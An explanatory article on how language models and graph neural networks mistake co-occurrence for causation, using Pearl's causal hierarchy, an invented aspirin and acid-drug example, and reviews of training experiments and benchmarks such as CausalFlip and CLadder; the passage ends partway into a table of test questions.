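# Co-occurrence mistaken for cause in language and graph models, and causal-aware graph methods as a remedy

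## Association, intervention and counterfactual: which data can answer which question

A spurious correlation is an association between two things that does not come from one causing the other. For example, patients who take a stomach medicine may have fewer heart attacks than patients who don't, even if the medicine has no effect on heart attacks. Machine-learning models are good at finding associations, but the usual training gives them no way to distinguish which ones are spurious.

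The problem affects both language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and graph neural networks (GNNs). Language models learn from text, while GNNs learn from graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds, proteins that bind to one another, or patients linked to their diagnoses. Either kind of model can get its training answers right by relying on a spurious correlation, which researchers call a shortcut. The shortcut becomes harmful when someone uses the model to decide which drug to give or which gene to switch off.

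Causal-aware graph methods try to avoid mistaking co-occurrence for cause by building in a causal assumption, for instance that only one part of a molecule determines whether it is toxic. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, review such methods for medicine and are optimistic about them, but warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal vocabulary without the evidence to back it. Judging these methods requires some theory, because the data that models usually train on leave many causal questions open, no matter how much data there is.

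### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical account of them. Association questions are about what one observation reveals about another, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. Intervention questions are about what happens if somebody acts, such as whether a patient's headache will go away if they take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after the patient took aspirin would have gone away without it.

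An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Of 1,000 patients, 500 take aspirin. Aspirin can irritate the stomach, so doctors often prescribe an acid-reducing drug with it. Here, 400 of the 500 aspirin users take the acid-reducing drug, compared with 100 of the 500 other patients. The risk of a heart attack is 5% with aspirin and 15% without it, and the acid-reducing drug has no effect on that risk.

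| Heart attacks | Take the acid drug | Do not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin users | 20 in 400 | 5 in 100 |
| Others | 15 in 100 | 60 in 400 |
| All patients | 35 in 500 (7%) | 65 in 500 (13%) |

The bottom row alone shows that users of the acid drug have about half the heart attack risk of non-users. This is true and helps predict which patients will have a heart attack, but it is no use for deciding whether to give them the drug to prevent one. If all 1,000 patients took the acid drug, 500 would still take aspirin and 500 still wouldn't, so 25 + 75 = 100 of them, or 10%, would have heart attacks. If nobody took it, the number would also be 100.

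Aspirin is a confounder here: a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate without either affecting the other.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Stating this precisely takes a structural causal model. As Bareinboim and colleagues define it, such a model has four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model is about; a set of functions F, one for each variable in V, which compute its value from its direct causes and its background factors; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background. For the 1,000 patients, write A for aspirin, D for the acid drug and H for a heart attack, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let each background variable be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The model is then

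$$A \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } U_A < 0.5, \text{ else } 0$$

$$D \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } U_D < 0.2 + 0.6A, \text{ else } 0$$

$$H \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } U_H < 0.15 - 0.10A, \text{ else } 0$$

D does not appear in the equation for H, which means that the acid drug has no effect on heart attacks in this model. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation it appears in. Here, one arrow goes from aspirin to the acid drug and another from aspirin to heart attacks, but there is none between the acid drug and heart attacks.

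An intervention, written do(D = 1), replaces the equation for D with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observing D = 1 instead selects the patients for whom the original equation gave 1, and four in five of them are aspirin users. Hence P(H = 1 | D = 1) is 0.07, while P(H = 1 | do(D = 1)) is 0.10. A randomised trial carries out the replacement physically, because a coin toss determines D instead of the doctors' habits.

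Nobody needs a trial to get the 10%, though, provided that the records include aspirin. The observed risk and the risk under intervention are averages of the same quantities:

$$P(H \mid D=d) = \sum_a P(H \mid D=d, A=a)\, P(A=a \mid D=d)$$

$$P(H \mid do(D=d)) = \sum_a P(H \mid D=d, A=a)\, P(A=a)$$

The second line, known as the adjustment formula or backdoor adjustment, differs from the first only in its weights. Among users of the acid drug, 80% take aspirin, so the observed risk is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.07. Among all patients, 50% take aspirin, so the risk under intervention is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.10. For patients without the acid drug, the observed risk is 13% and the same adjustment gives 10%.

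The formula is reliable only if the causal graph is correct. If the arrow between the drugs ran the other way, doctors would prescribe the acid drug for heartburn and then feel free to add aspirin because the stomach had some protection. Every count in the table could stay the same, but the acid drug would now prevent heart attacks by way of the aspirin, and giving it to everyone would lower the risk to 7%. Adjusting for aspirin would wrongly give 10%. More records of the same kind would never show which graph is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a similar pair of models, in which a chain of three variables runs forwards in one and backwards in the other, with identical observational data but different effects.

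The confounder also has to be recorded, and many people buy aspirin over the counter, so their use may not be. Without data on aspirin, there is nothing to sum over, and even a correct causal graph may not help. Another pair of models from Bareinboim and colleagues share a graph with a hidden confounder and generate the same data, but the probability of the outcome under intervention is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. In such a case, the data can only narrow the answer to a range. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the formula. If everyone took the acid drug, the 500 who already take it would still have 35 heart attacks. The bottom row of the table doesn't show what would happen to the other 500 if they took it, so they could have anywhere from 0 to 500. The risk under do(D = 1) therefore lies between 3.5% and 53.5%, a range too wide to be useful.

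The acid drug is harmless, but confounding can also make a dangerous treatment look good, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with a model. In their model, some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients develop a certain symptom. Physicians give a drug mostly to patients with the symptom. The drug helps resistant patients, and everyone else who takes it dies. Survival is 74% among treated patients and 32% among untreated ones, so the drug appears to be very effective. However, only 25% would survive if everyone were treated, compared with 40% if no one were. The physicians mostly treat the patients whom the drug helps, so a health official who extended treatment to everyone on the basis of their results would increase deaths.

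### Why training rewards association

A language model learns by predicting the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so it is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, P(next word | preceding words). Fokoué (2026) points out in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that this quantity has the form P(Y | X), with no do-operator. If such a model is trained on the notes of the 1,000 patients, with aspirin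 left out of the notes, it minimizes its loss by assigning a 7% probability to a heart attack after the words "takes an acid-reducing drug".

A GNN starts with a list of numbers for each node v, which describes it; for an atom this might be its element and its charge. In every round, or layer, each node collects its neighbours' lists and combines them with its own. A simple version of the update is

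$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_v^{(k)} + W_2 \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k)}\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the list for node v after k rounds, N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers call this message passing. After k rounds a node's list can reflect anything up to k steps away. To make a prediction about a whole graph, say whether a molecule is toxic, the model pools the lists of all the nodes and passes the result through a final layer, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions come close to the known labels. Nothing in this procedure marks an edge as causal. The sum handles a neighbour that causes v, a neighbour that v causes and a neighbour that merely shares a cause with v in the same way, and Mesinovic and colleagues make this complaint about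 standard GNNs in general.

Next-word prediction and the fitting of a GNN to labels are both standard training, or empirical risk minimisation in the statisticians' term: pick the parameters that make the average error on the training data as small as possible,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for example i, $y_i$ is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. For the 1,000 patients one can compute what this objective rewards. A model that predicts 10% for everybody, the right answer to the intervention question, has an average loss of 0.325 (with natural logarithms). A model that predicts 7% for users of the acid drug and 13% for the rest has 0.320, so training will prefer it. If aspirin is on record, a model that predicts 5% for aspirin users and 15% for others does better still, at 0.311, and the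 acid drug then has nothing to add. So standard training does not always end in a shortcut. The danger arises when the real cause is absent from the data, or poorly recorded, or harder for the model to pick up than something that tends to accompany it.

The damage appears when the model is used in a new environment. An environment is a setting, such as one hospital or one laboratory, where the data follow the same distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Suppose a second invented hospital gives the acid drug mainly to patients who do not take aspirin, so that 100 of its 500 aspirin users and 400 of its 500 other patients receive it. There, users of the acid drug have the higher risk, 13% against 7%, and the model from the first hospital predicts exactly the reverse. Its average loss rises to 0.341, which is worse than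 predicting 10% for every patient. But the risks with and without aspirin are still 5% and 15%. Many causal-aware methods use this contrast by looking for relations that stay the same across environments, in the hope that those are the causal ones.

Fokoué states a theorem to this effect. A predictor that uses spurious features does badly in some environment, one that uses only causal features does well in all of them, and standard training in a single environment produces a predictor that uses spurious features whenever that environment contains any. The last claim is too strong. In the first hospital, the acid drug is spuriously correlated with heart attacks, but if aspirin use is recorded and there are enough patients, standard training produces a predictor that doesn't use the drug.

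Some real shifts can be explained without a confounder. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a screening system for diabetic eye disease that performed well in the laboratory but rejected patients' images as ungradable in community clinics because the lighting and protocol were different. They also describe pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, which is much closer to the aspirin example.

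### The patient who took aspirin and stayed well

Suppose a coin toss had decided who took aspirin, so that the 5% and the 15% came from a randomised trial. The intervention question would then have an answer: aspirin cuts the risk of a heart attack by ten percentage points. A counterfactual question is whether one particular woman in the aspirin group, who had no heart attack, would have had one without the aspirin.

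Suppose for now that each patient's outcome with aspirin and her outcome without it are both fixed in advance. Some patients have an attack either way, and some have none either way. Aspirin saves those who have an attack only without it and harms those who have one only with it. The trial determines two sums. Patients who have an attack either way make up 5% of the population together with those aspirin harms, and 15% together with those it saves. The share harmed could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 5%. If aspirin harms nobody, it saves 10%, and since 95% of aspirin users have no attack, the woman's chance of being one of the saved is 10/95, or 10.5%. If aspirin harms 5%, it saves 15%, and her chance is 15/95, or 15.8%. Any value in between fits the trial equally well. A larger trial would estimate the 5% and the 15% more precisely but would not narrow the interval between these two chances.

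Tian and Pearl derive the general formula. Write x for taking aspirin, y for having no heart attack, and x′ and y′ for their opposites. If the treatment is as good as random, then

$$\frac{\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}$$

PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that y would not have happened without x, given that both happened. Tian and Pearl also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions.

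How informative the bounds are depends on the patient. For a man in the other group, who went without aspirin and had a heart attack, data from the same trial put the chance that aspirin would have prevented it between 67% and 100%. The lower bound on PN is also relevant in law, where courts have often held a party responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. When the risk more than doubles, the lower bound exceeds 50%, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the illness.

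Getting a single figure requires a further assumption. If aspirin never causes a heart attack, an assumption known as monotonicity, the woman's figure is exactly 10.5%, the lower bound. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drop the assumption that outcomes are fixed in advance and study models in which some chance remains even after everything about the patient is specified. Allowing for chance does not by itself change Tian and Pearl's bounds. In the extreme case, however, where aspirin is the only factor that matters and the rest is chance, the figure becomes 15%. Her outcome with aspirin then carries no information about what would have happened without it, so her risk without aspirin would have been the same as that of anyone in the other group.

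The trial result cannot show which of these assumptions is correct. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore treats the last step as the analyst's choice, "arbitrary and unfalsifiable", to be kept separate from the part of the model that experiments can test. Watson and Beckers mention the statistician Philip Dawid, who goes further and doubts that many problems in causal inference need counterfactuals. His doubt is reasonable when the problem is whether to recommend aspirin, since the trial result is enough to decide that, but it is not enough to decide whether a particular death was somebody's fault.

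Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities, although many people believe they can measure none. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduced a procedure in 2015 for sampling directly from a counterfactual distribution, and Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, take up the open question of which other counterfactual quantities an experiment can measure. For example, an experimenter can ask patients whether they were about to take aspirin, record the answer, and only then toss the coin that assigns treatment. The data will show how people who would have chosen aspirin fare without it, which is a counterfactual quantity. In a follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) work out what else one can infer from such data. The woman in the aspirin group is a harder case, because her outcome with aspirin is already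 known and nobody can observe the same months of her life without it.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The two ends of her interval correspond to two structural causal models. In the equations given earlier, a heart attack occurs if $U_H$ is below 0.05 with aspirin and below 0.15 without. Everyone who has an attack with aspirin would therefore also have had one without it, and the answer to the counterfactual question is 10.5%. The second model changes only the rule for aspirin users, who now have an attack if $U_H$ is above 0.95. All the observed frequencies and the results of every trial one could run on these variables stay the same, but the answer is now 15.8%.

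Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. They say that a higher level collapses to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that agrees with it on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level questions. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem is that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of being one of them.

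Observational data alone never determine all the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same observational data and different effects. Experiments do occasionally determine all the counterfactuals. If X is a coin toss and Y simply copies X, for example, experiments can answer every counterfactual question about the pair. Models like this have measure zero in the mathematical space of models, but that doesn't tell us how often such mechanisms occur in the world, and engineers build them all the time. A hospital, however, is not such a simple mechanism.

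The theorem still applies to larger or more flexible neural networks. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built structural causal models out of neural networks and proved that every structural causal model has a neural counterpart that matches it on all three levels. But many neural models fit the same observational data perfectly and predict different effects for an intervention, so training on those data gives no reason to expect the right model.

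Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that causal inference from observational data remains possible, because the theorem covers only data with no assumptions added. Given a causal graph without hidden confounders, one can use observational data to answer every intervention question about its variables, as in the acid drug example with the adjustment formula. If the graph has hidden confounders, one can still answer some of these questions. Trial data are enough to determine the effect of whatever the trial varied. Combined with monotonicity, they also gave an exact answer to the counterfactual question about the woman who took aspirin. Without monotonicity, they narrowed the answer to a range of about five percentage points. A causal-aware graph method trained on ordinary observational data can therefore reach causal conclusions, but all of them depend on the assumption its designers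 put in and on whether that assumption is true of the molecules or patients in question.

The theorem covers a learner that has only observational data on the variables at issue, such as patient records. It does not support Fokoué's harsher conclusion that language models are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", because text also includes reports of trials. For example, the training text may well include a sentence reporting that an acid-reducing drug made no difference to heart attacks when researchers assigned it at random, which answers an intervention question. Whether next-word prediction turns such sentences into causal knowledge is disputed.

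## Training experiments: how language models come to treat co-occurrence as cause

A language model can answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" correctly in two ways. It can recite the answer because its training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" many times, or it can infer the answer from text that reports something else, such as the order of events or the result of a trial. Zečević and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that language models only recite. If they are right, a model cannot help predict the effects of a drug before someone has written about them.

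To study how language models come to treat co-occurrence as cause, researchers have trained models on invented facts or counted what appears in the training text of models for which that text is public. Asking a commercial model about smoking cannot settle the question, because its training text certainly contains the answer.

### Invented events

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) drew a random causal graph over 100 numbered events and generated 40,000 short descriptions from it, without ever stating outright that one event caused another. Sentences described the order of two events in time ("event40 happened before event28"), whether they took place in the same location, or whether one would still have happened without the other. The researchers then further trained Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, on these descriptions.

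To test the trained model, Joshi and colleagues took pairs of events that the hidden graph links and compared the probabilities the model gave to three kinds of sentence: the first event causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The prompt did not include the descriptions, so the model could use only what it had learned in training. They chose this set-up because it resembles training a model on medical journals and then asking it what causes what.

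In one run, every training sentence named the earlier event first, as in "event3 happened before event5". The model picked the right cause for 93% of pairs when the test sentence named the cause first ("event3 can cause event5"), but for 2% when it named the effect first ("event5 can be caused by event3"). When the training sentences named the later event first, the model was right for 0% of pairs with the cause first and 100% with the effect first.

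Joshi and colleagues describe this as a rule that whatever comes first in the sentence is the cause. Results in their appendix indicate that the model had learned something cruder, that "event5" comes after "event3" whatever words stand in between. When the test mixed both word orders, the model picked the right cause for only 23% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The same pattern appeared, at 98% and 1%, with test sentences that have nothing to do with causes, such as "event3 is related to event5".

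The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 behaved the same way as the 7-billion one. But putting a tenth of the training sentences in the opposite order weakened the tendency considerably, and ordinary text is much more mixed. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a public training corpus, for 40 well-known causal relations and found that the cause came before the effect in 61% of the passages that mention both close together. Word order alone is therefore probably a minor problem outside these experiments.

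Mixing word orders did not remove a second error, the post hoc fallacy. After reading that one event happened before another, models of all three sizes chose "the earlier event caused the later one" more often than chance, and the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones. When the only options were "causes" and "does not cause", the 7-billion-parameter model chose "causes" for 71% of pairs.

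All the pairs in this test were cause and effect in the hidden graph, so the model's answers were true. But the inference was faulty, because the order of two events rules out one direction of causation without establishing the other. As a remedy, Joshi and colleagues propose adding plain statements about some pairs ("event10 can cause event12", "event6 does not cause event8"). When they did this, the model preferred "no causal relation" to "causes" for the remaining pairs. That answer was more cautious, but it was false because these pairs were also cause and effect. The test did not offer the right answer, which was that the order of events doesn't settle whether one causes the other.

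Some inferences did work. With word order mixed, the 7-billion model scored as follows.

| What the training sentences said | What follows | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event came before the other | The later did not cause the earlier | 77% | 50% |
| The events were in different places | Neither caused the other | 85% | 33% |
| The second would not have happened without the first | The first caused the second | 29% | 33% |
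| The second would have happened anyway | The first did not cause the second | 54% | 50% |

The third row is the most damaging, because a person who hears that the pavement would have been dry without the rain understands that the rain made it wet. Larger models improved on the fourth row but not on the third. The wording of the training examples may be partly to blame. In one example, the premise is that event33 did not occur and that event84 "has no other causes", the question is whether event84 would still happen, and the answer is yes. The word "other" suggests that event33 is a cause of event84, which the answer contradicts.

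Llama 2 is now an old model, and the test measured the probability of a single final token, whereas current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer. The experiment is good evidence about what a model of that generation stores in its weights when fine-tuned on plain text, but it provides little evidence about what a 2026 model can work out from events described in its prompt.

### Counting the training text

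Invented events allow full control, but they differ greatly from the text that models usually learn from. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of words appear in the same document in the Pile, then had models trained on the Pile complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The largest model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. In the Pile, "Bell Labs" appears with "Google" in 5,167 documents and with "Nokia" in 1,744.

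In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. Where the right answer was very rare, the figure reached 95%, but in those cases almost any wrong answer would co-occur with the subject more often. Kang and Choi also tried a baseline that better indicates why training rewards co-occurrence. It chooses whichever plausible answer most often shares a document with the subject, and it gets about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. Because this shortcut works so often, it is hard to train away. When Kang and Choi dropped the half of their fine-tuning examples with the most frequent pairs, the model learned more of the rare facts it was shown but did no better on rare facts it had not been shown. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made fewer errors overall but still did worse on rare facts than on common ones. OpenAI has not published the training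 data for these models, so Kang and Choi had to use the Pile as a stand-in.

Frequency also affects how a model stores a fact. As a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it turns the name into a list of numbers s, and after many further layers it arrives at another list, from which it produces "trumpet". For some relations, a single matrix W and a fixed offset b approximate all those layers for nearly every musician and instrument:

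$$F(s) \approx W s + b$$

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for such linear shortcuts through the network in 25 factual relations. They tested each one by editing the model's internal numbers for one subject and checking whether the model then gave another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of how often the subjects and objects appear together. The edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,100 times in the training text for GPT-J, 2,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter version of the fully open model OLMo, and 4,400 times for its 1-billion version. The stage of training made little difference, so relations that reached the count early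 had a linear form early.

But co-occurrence counts explain less as training goes on, at least in one setting. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used speech to children, with one set of tokens for things in the surroundings and another for the spoken words. It measured how much a thing's presence helped a model predict its name. Early in training, the benefit depended on how often the two tokens had appeared together. Later improvements did not, so the models must have been learning something besides frequency.

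Facts about capitals, owners and instruments are not causal facts. The correlations between frequency and accuracy may not be causal either, because facts that appear often may also be simpler or more plainly stated, and that might be what helps the model. Ruling this out requires an experiment that changes the frequency and keeps everything else the same.

In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) counted causal statements in the training text of two open models, OLMo and BLOOM. In Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across both models' corpora, correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones. OLMo was better at telling cause from effect the more often its training text stated the relation, with rank correlations of 0.95 and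 0.87 on two collections of causal relations. These correlations use averages over groups of relations with similar counts, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would for single relations. OLMo was also less sure of a true relation when the reversed statement was comparatively common.

Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each one 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into ordinary documents, and fine-tuned OLMo on the result. Accuracy rose with every increase. Because the relations were invented and the researchers chose the counts, repetition itself must have caused the improvement. But the effect was small, and accuracy was still only around 50% after 1,000 repetitions. In a further test, they kept the 1,000 true statements and added up to 1,000 reversed or negated ones, and the model affirmed the true relation less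 often as the contradictions increased. Even with no contradictions, it affirmed the true relation only about a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning on repeated sentences therefore appears to be a poor way to teach a model causal facts.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on an 89-billion-token collection of healthcare text with models trained on general web text, and examined how readily each would prescribe opioids to different patients. The models trained on healthcare text overprescribed to patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native and to those described as Middle Eastern or North African, and underprescribed to the elderly. The models trained on web text had different biases. Training on specialised text therefore doesn't remove this kind of error and may only replace one set of biases with another. The comparison doesn't show which sentences caused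 the biases, because the collections differ in many ways and the biases also varied with the design of the model.

### Same events, opposite answers

In the studies of frequency, the association in the training text usually pointed towards the right answer. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, built a set of questions in which it points towards the wrong one. Take three events: the monsoon season, umbrella sales and traffic jams. The monsoon increases both of the others, so it is a confounder, and umbrella sales have no effect on traffic. Two questions about them go roughly like this:

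- Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No)
- Will the monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

One question of each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that learns to connect umbrellas, traffic and monsoons with "No" will wrongly answer "No" to the test question. It can't rely on the form of the question either, because other triples reverse the answers. For example, typing practice increases typing speed whether or not it is the city's budget week, so for that triple the first form of question gets a "Yes" and the second a "No".

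Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on three causal structures, with 1,000 questions for each. The structures were confounders, like the monsoon; chains, in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third; and colliders, in which two events both cause a third.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
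| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually withdrawn | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The model in the second row scored almost the same after training as before, so it seems to have learned very little from the answers, whether a shortcut or a causal rule. Wang and colleagues take this row as a sign that standard training relies on the surface similarity of questions. But a model that consistently relied on similarity would carry the wrong answer over from each training question to its partner and score well below 50%.

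The reasoning steps may help for a simpler reason than better causal judgment. For a confounder question, the training example includes the statement that no causal path leads from the first event to the second and that adjusting for the third "closes the backdoor" between them. The test question is about the same three events, so the model may only have to recall the causal structure it was given in training and apply it to a different question. That takes more than repeating an answer, but a test with new events would be needed to show that the model can work out the structure itself.

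The method in the last row of the table first trains a model on full reasoning steps, then gradually removes them from training, starting with the earliest words. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the model less dependent on wording. When they put an irrelevant passage before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and 9 points for the model trained with their method. Again, there is a simpler possible explanation. The irrelevant passage came first, so the method would have removed it before the reasoning, which could account for the smaller drop.

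### Replacing the events with letters

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) remove the familiar events that can mislead a model, without using a graph network or changing the model's design. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, first finds the events in a question and replaces them with placeholders, which then become random capital letters. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "K = 1". The model being trained receives only the letters in place of the events, both in training and in use. Because the letters change at random from one question to the next, the model can't associate them with an answer and can learn only from the structure of the question.

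Gui and Ji fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of yes-or-no questions. PrOntoQA consists of logical deductions, while each question in CLadder describes a causal graph with some probabilities and asks for a conclusion. Each set has three versions, which use familiar events, implausible combinations of events, or nonsense words. They trained the model only on the familiar versions.

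| Training | Familiar | Implausible | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, standard | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, letters | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| CLadder, 100 examples, standard | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| CLadder, 100 examples, letters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| CLadder, full data, standard | 95.4% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| CLadder, full data, letters | 93.1% | 94.6% | 88.6% |

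(The PrOntoQA rows are for training on answers alone, the CLadder rows for training with reasoning steps.)

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for the method. Standard training produced a nearly perfect score that collapsed when the events stopped making sense, and the letters prevented most of that drop. But the letters also lowered accuracy on familiar questions. Gui and Ji write that it falls by no more than 3%, which is true with the full training data, but with 100 examples it fell by almost 11 points on PrOntoQA. On CLadder, the only one of the two datasets that is about causes, the letters helped when examples were scarce and made no real difference when there were plenty.

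The remedy also depends on the question containing everything needed to answer it, as CLadder's questions do. A doctor who asks whether an acid-reducing drug prevents heart attacks does not supply a causal graph. Replacing the names with letters, as in "Does K prevent M?", removes the misleading associations but also prevents the model from using what it learned about the drug in training.

This also affects how to read tests that replace names with placeholders and use models as released. *Caliper* (2026) ran such tests on three sets of causal questions. Its models included nine leading ones released between 2024 and 2026, and accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and question set, so newer models evidently still depend on familiar words. On questions about everyday causes and effects, however, some of that dependence is just knowledge of how the world works. CLadder is the fairer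 test, and Gui and Ji found that GPT-4o did no worse on it with nonsense words than with familiar events. On PrOntoQA, implausible events lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points when it answered directly, but by 6 points when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Are language models causal parrots?

The evidence for Zečević and colleagues' view is strongest when the benchmark itself is on the internet. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 beat existing methods on a range of causal tasks, including deciding which of two variables is the cause. But they also found that GPT-4, given part of the table of a well-known collection of cause-effect pairs, could reproduce 61% of the rest, so a high score on that collection is not evidence of inference. Feng and colleagues' counts are also consistent with Zečević and colleagues' view, as is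 the third row of Joshi and colleagues' results, where the model failed to infer "caused" from "it would not have happened without".

One reply is that reciting is more useful than the word "parrot" suggests. Training text includes reports of trials, so the Causal Hierarchy Theorem does not rule out correct answers to intervention questions, and for a well-studied drug a recited trial result may be all a patient needs. But next-word prediction doesn't weight a sentence by the quality of the study behind it. If a thousand web pages repeat a mistaken claim and one trial refutes it, Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the thousand pages will influence the model more.

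A bolder reply is that models do infer, and Feng and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for it. They asked models about relations such as whether rain causes flooding, either with no context or with a scenario that made the effect less likely, such as light rain in a city with good drains. In one collection of relations, GPT-4o affirmed 87% without context and 35% with an unfavourable scenario. OLMo, a much weaker model, went only from 90% to 62%. A model that could only repeat "rain causes flooding" would not have changed its answer. However, this is inference from information in the prompt, which is different from and easier than the inference from training text that Joshi and colleagues tested.

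Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained models from scratch on passive data, which the models could read but not influence, and found that they learned strategies that carried over to new causal structures. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial sequences and found that they learned which pairs of items are independent once a third is known. Methods for discovering causal graphs start from such independencies, but these alone cannot distinguish some graphs, such as a chain of three variables and its reverse. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that text often comes in temporal order, which can settle the direction. This works only if the order of the text matches the order of events and there is no hidden common cause. With a hidden common cause, inferring causation from order is the post hoc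 fallacy.

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) makes the most general claim, that language models determine causal structure in text by "variational induction". The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that are alike except in one circumstance to see whether the outcome changes. Training text contains vast numbers of passages that differ in only a word or two, but nobody arranged those differences as an experimenter would. If the notes of the 1,000 invented patients leave out aspirin, replacing "takes an acid-reducing drug" with "takes no acid-reducing drug" changes the frequency of heart attacks from 7% to 13%, so the drug would wrongly appear to make a difference. If the notes mention aspirin, comparing patients with the same aspirin use shows no difference, which is the right answer. The method therefore works only if the confounder is in the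 text, just as the adjustment formula works only if it is in the records.

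## Question sets: counterfactual tests of language models

Companies rarely publish the training text of leading models, so most of the evidence about those models comes from asking them questions. A useful question, like those in CausalFlip, is one where relying on co-occurrence leads to a different answer than reasoning about cause.

### Three questions about the acid drug

Suppose a prompt describes the 1,000 invented patients, gives all the counts, and states that the acid-reducing drug has no effect on heart attacks. One can then ask a question at each of Pearl's levels.

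| Level | Question | Answer from co-occurrence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do users of the acid drug have fewer heart attacks than non-users? | Yes, 7% against 13% | Yes, 7% against 13% |
| Intervention | Would there be fewer heart attacks if everyone took the acid drug? | Yes, 7% instead of 10% | No, 10% either way |
| Counterfactual | A man took neither drug and had a heart attack. Would he have had it if he had taken the acid drug? | Probably not, because only 7% of users have one | Yes |

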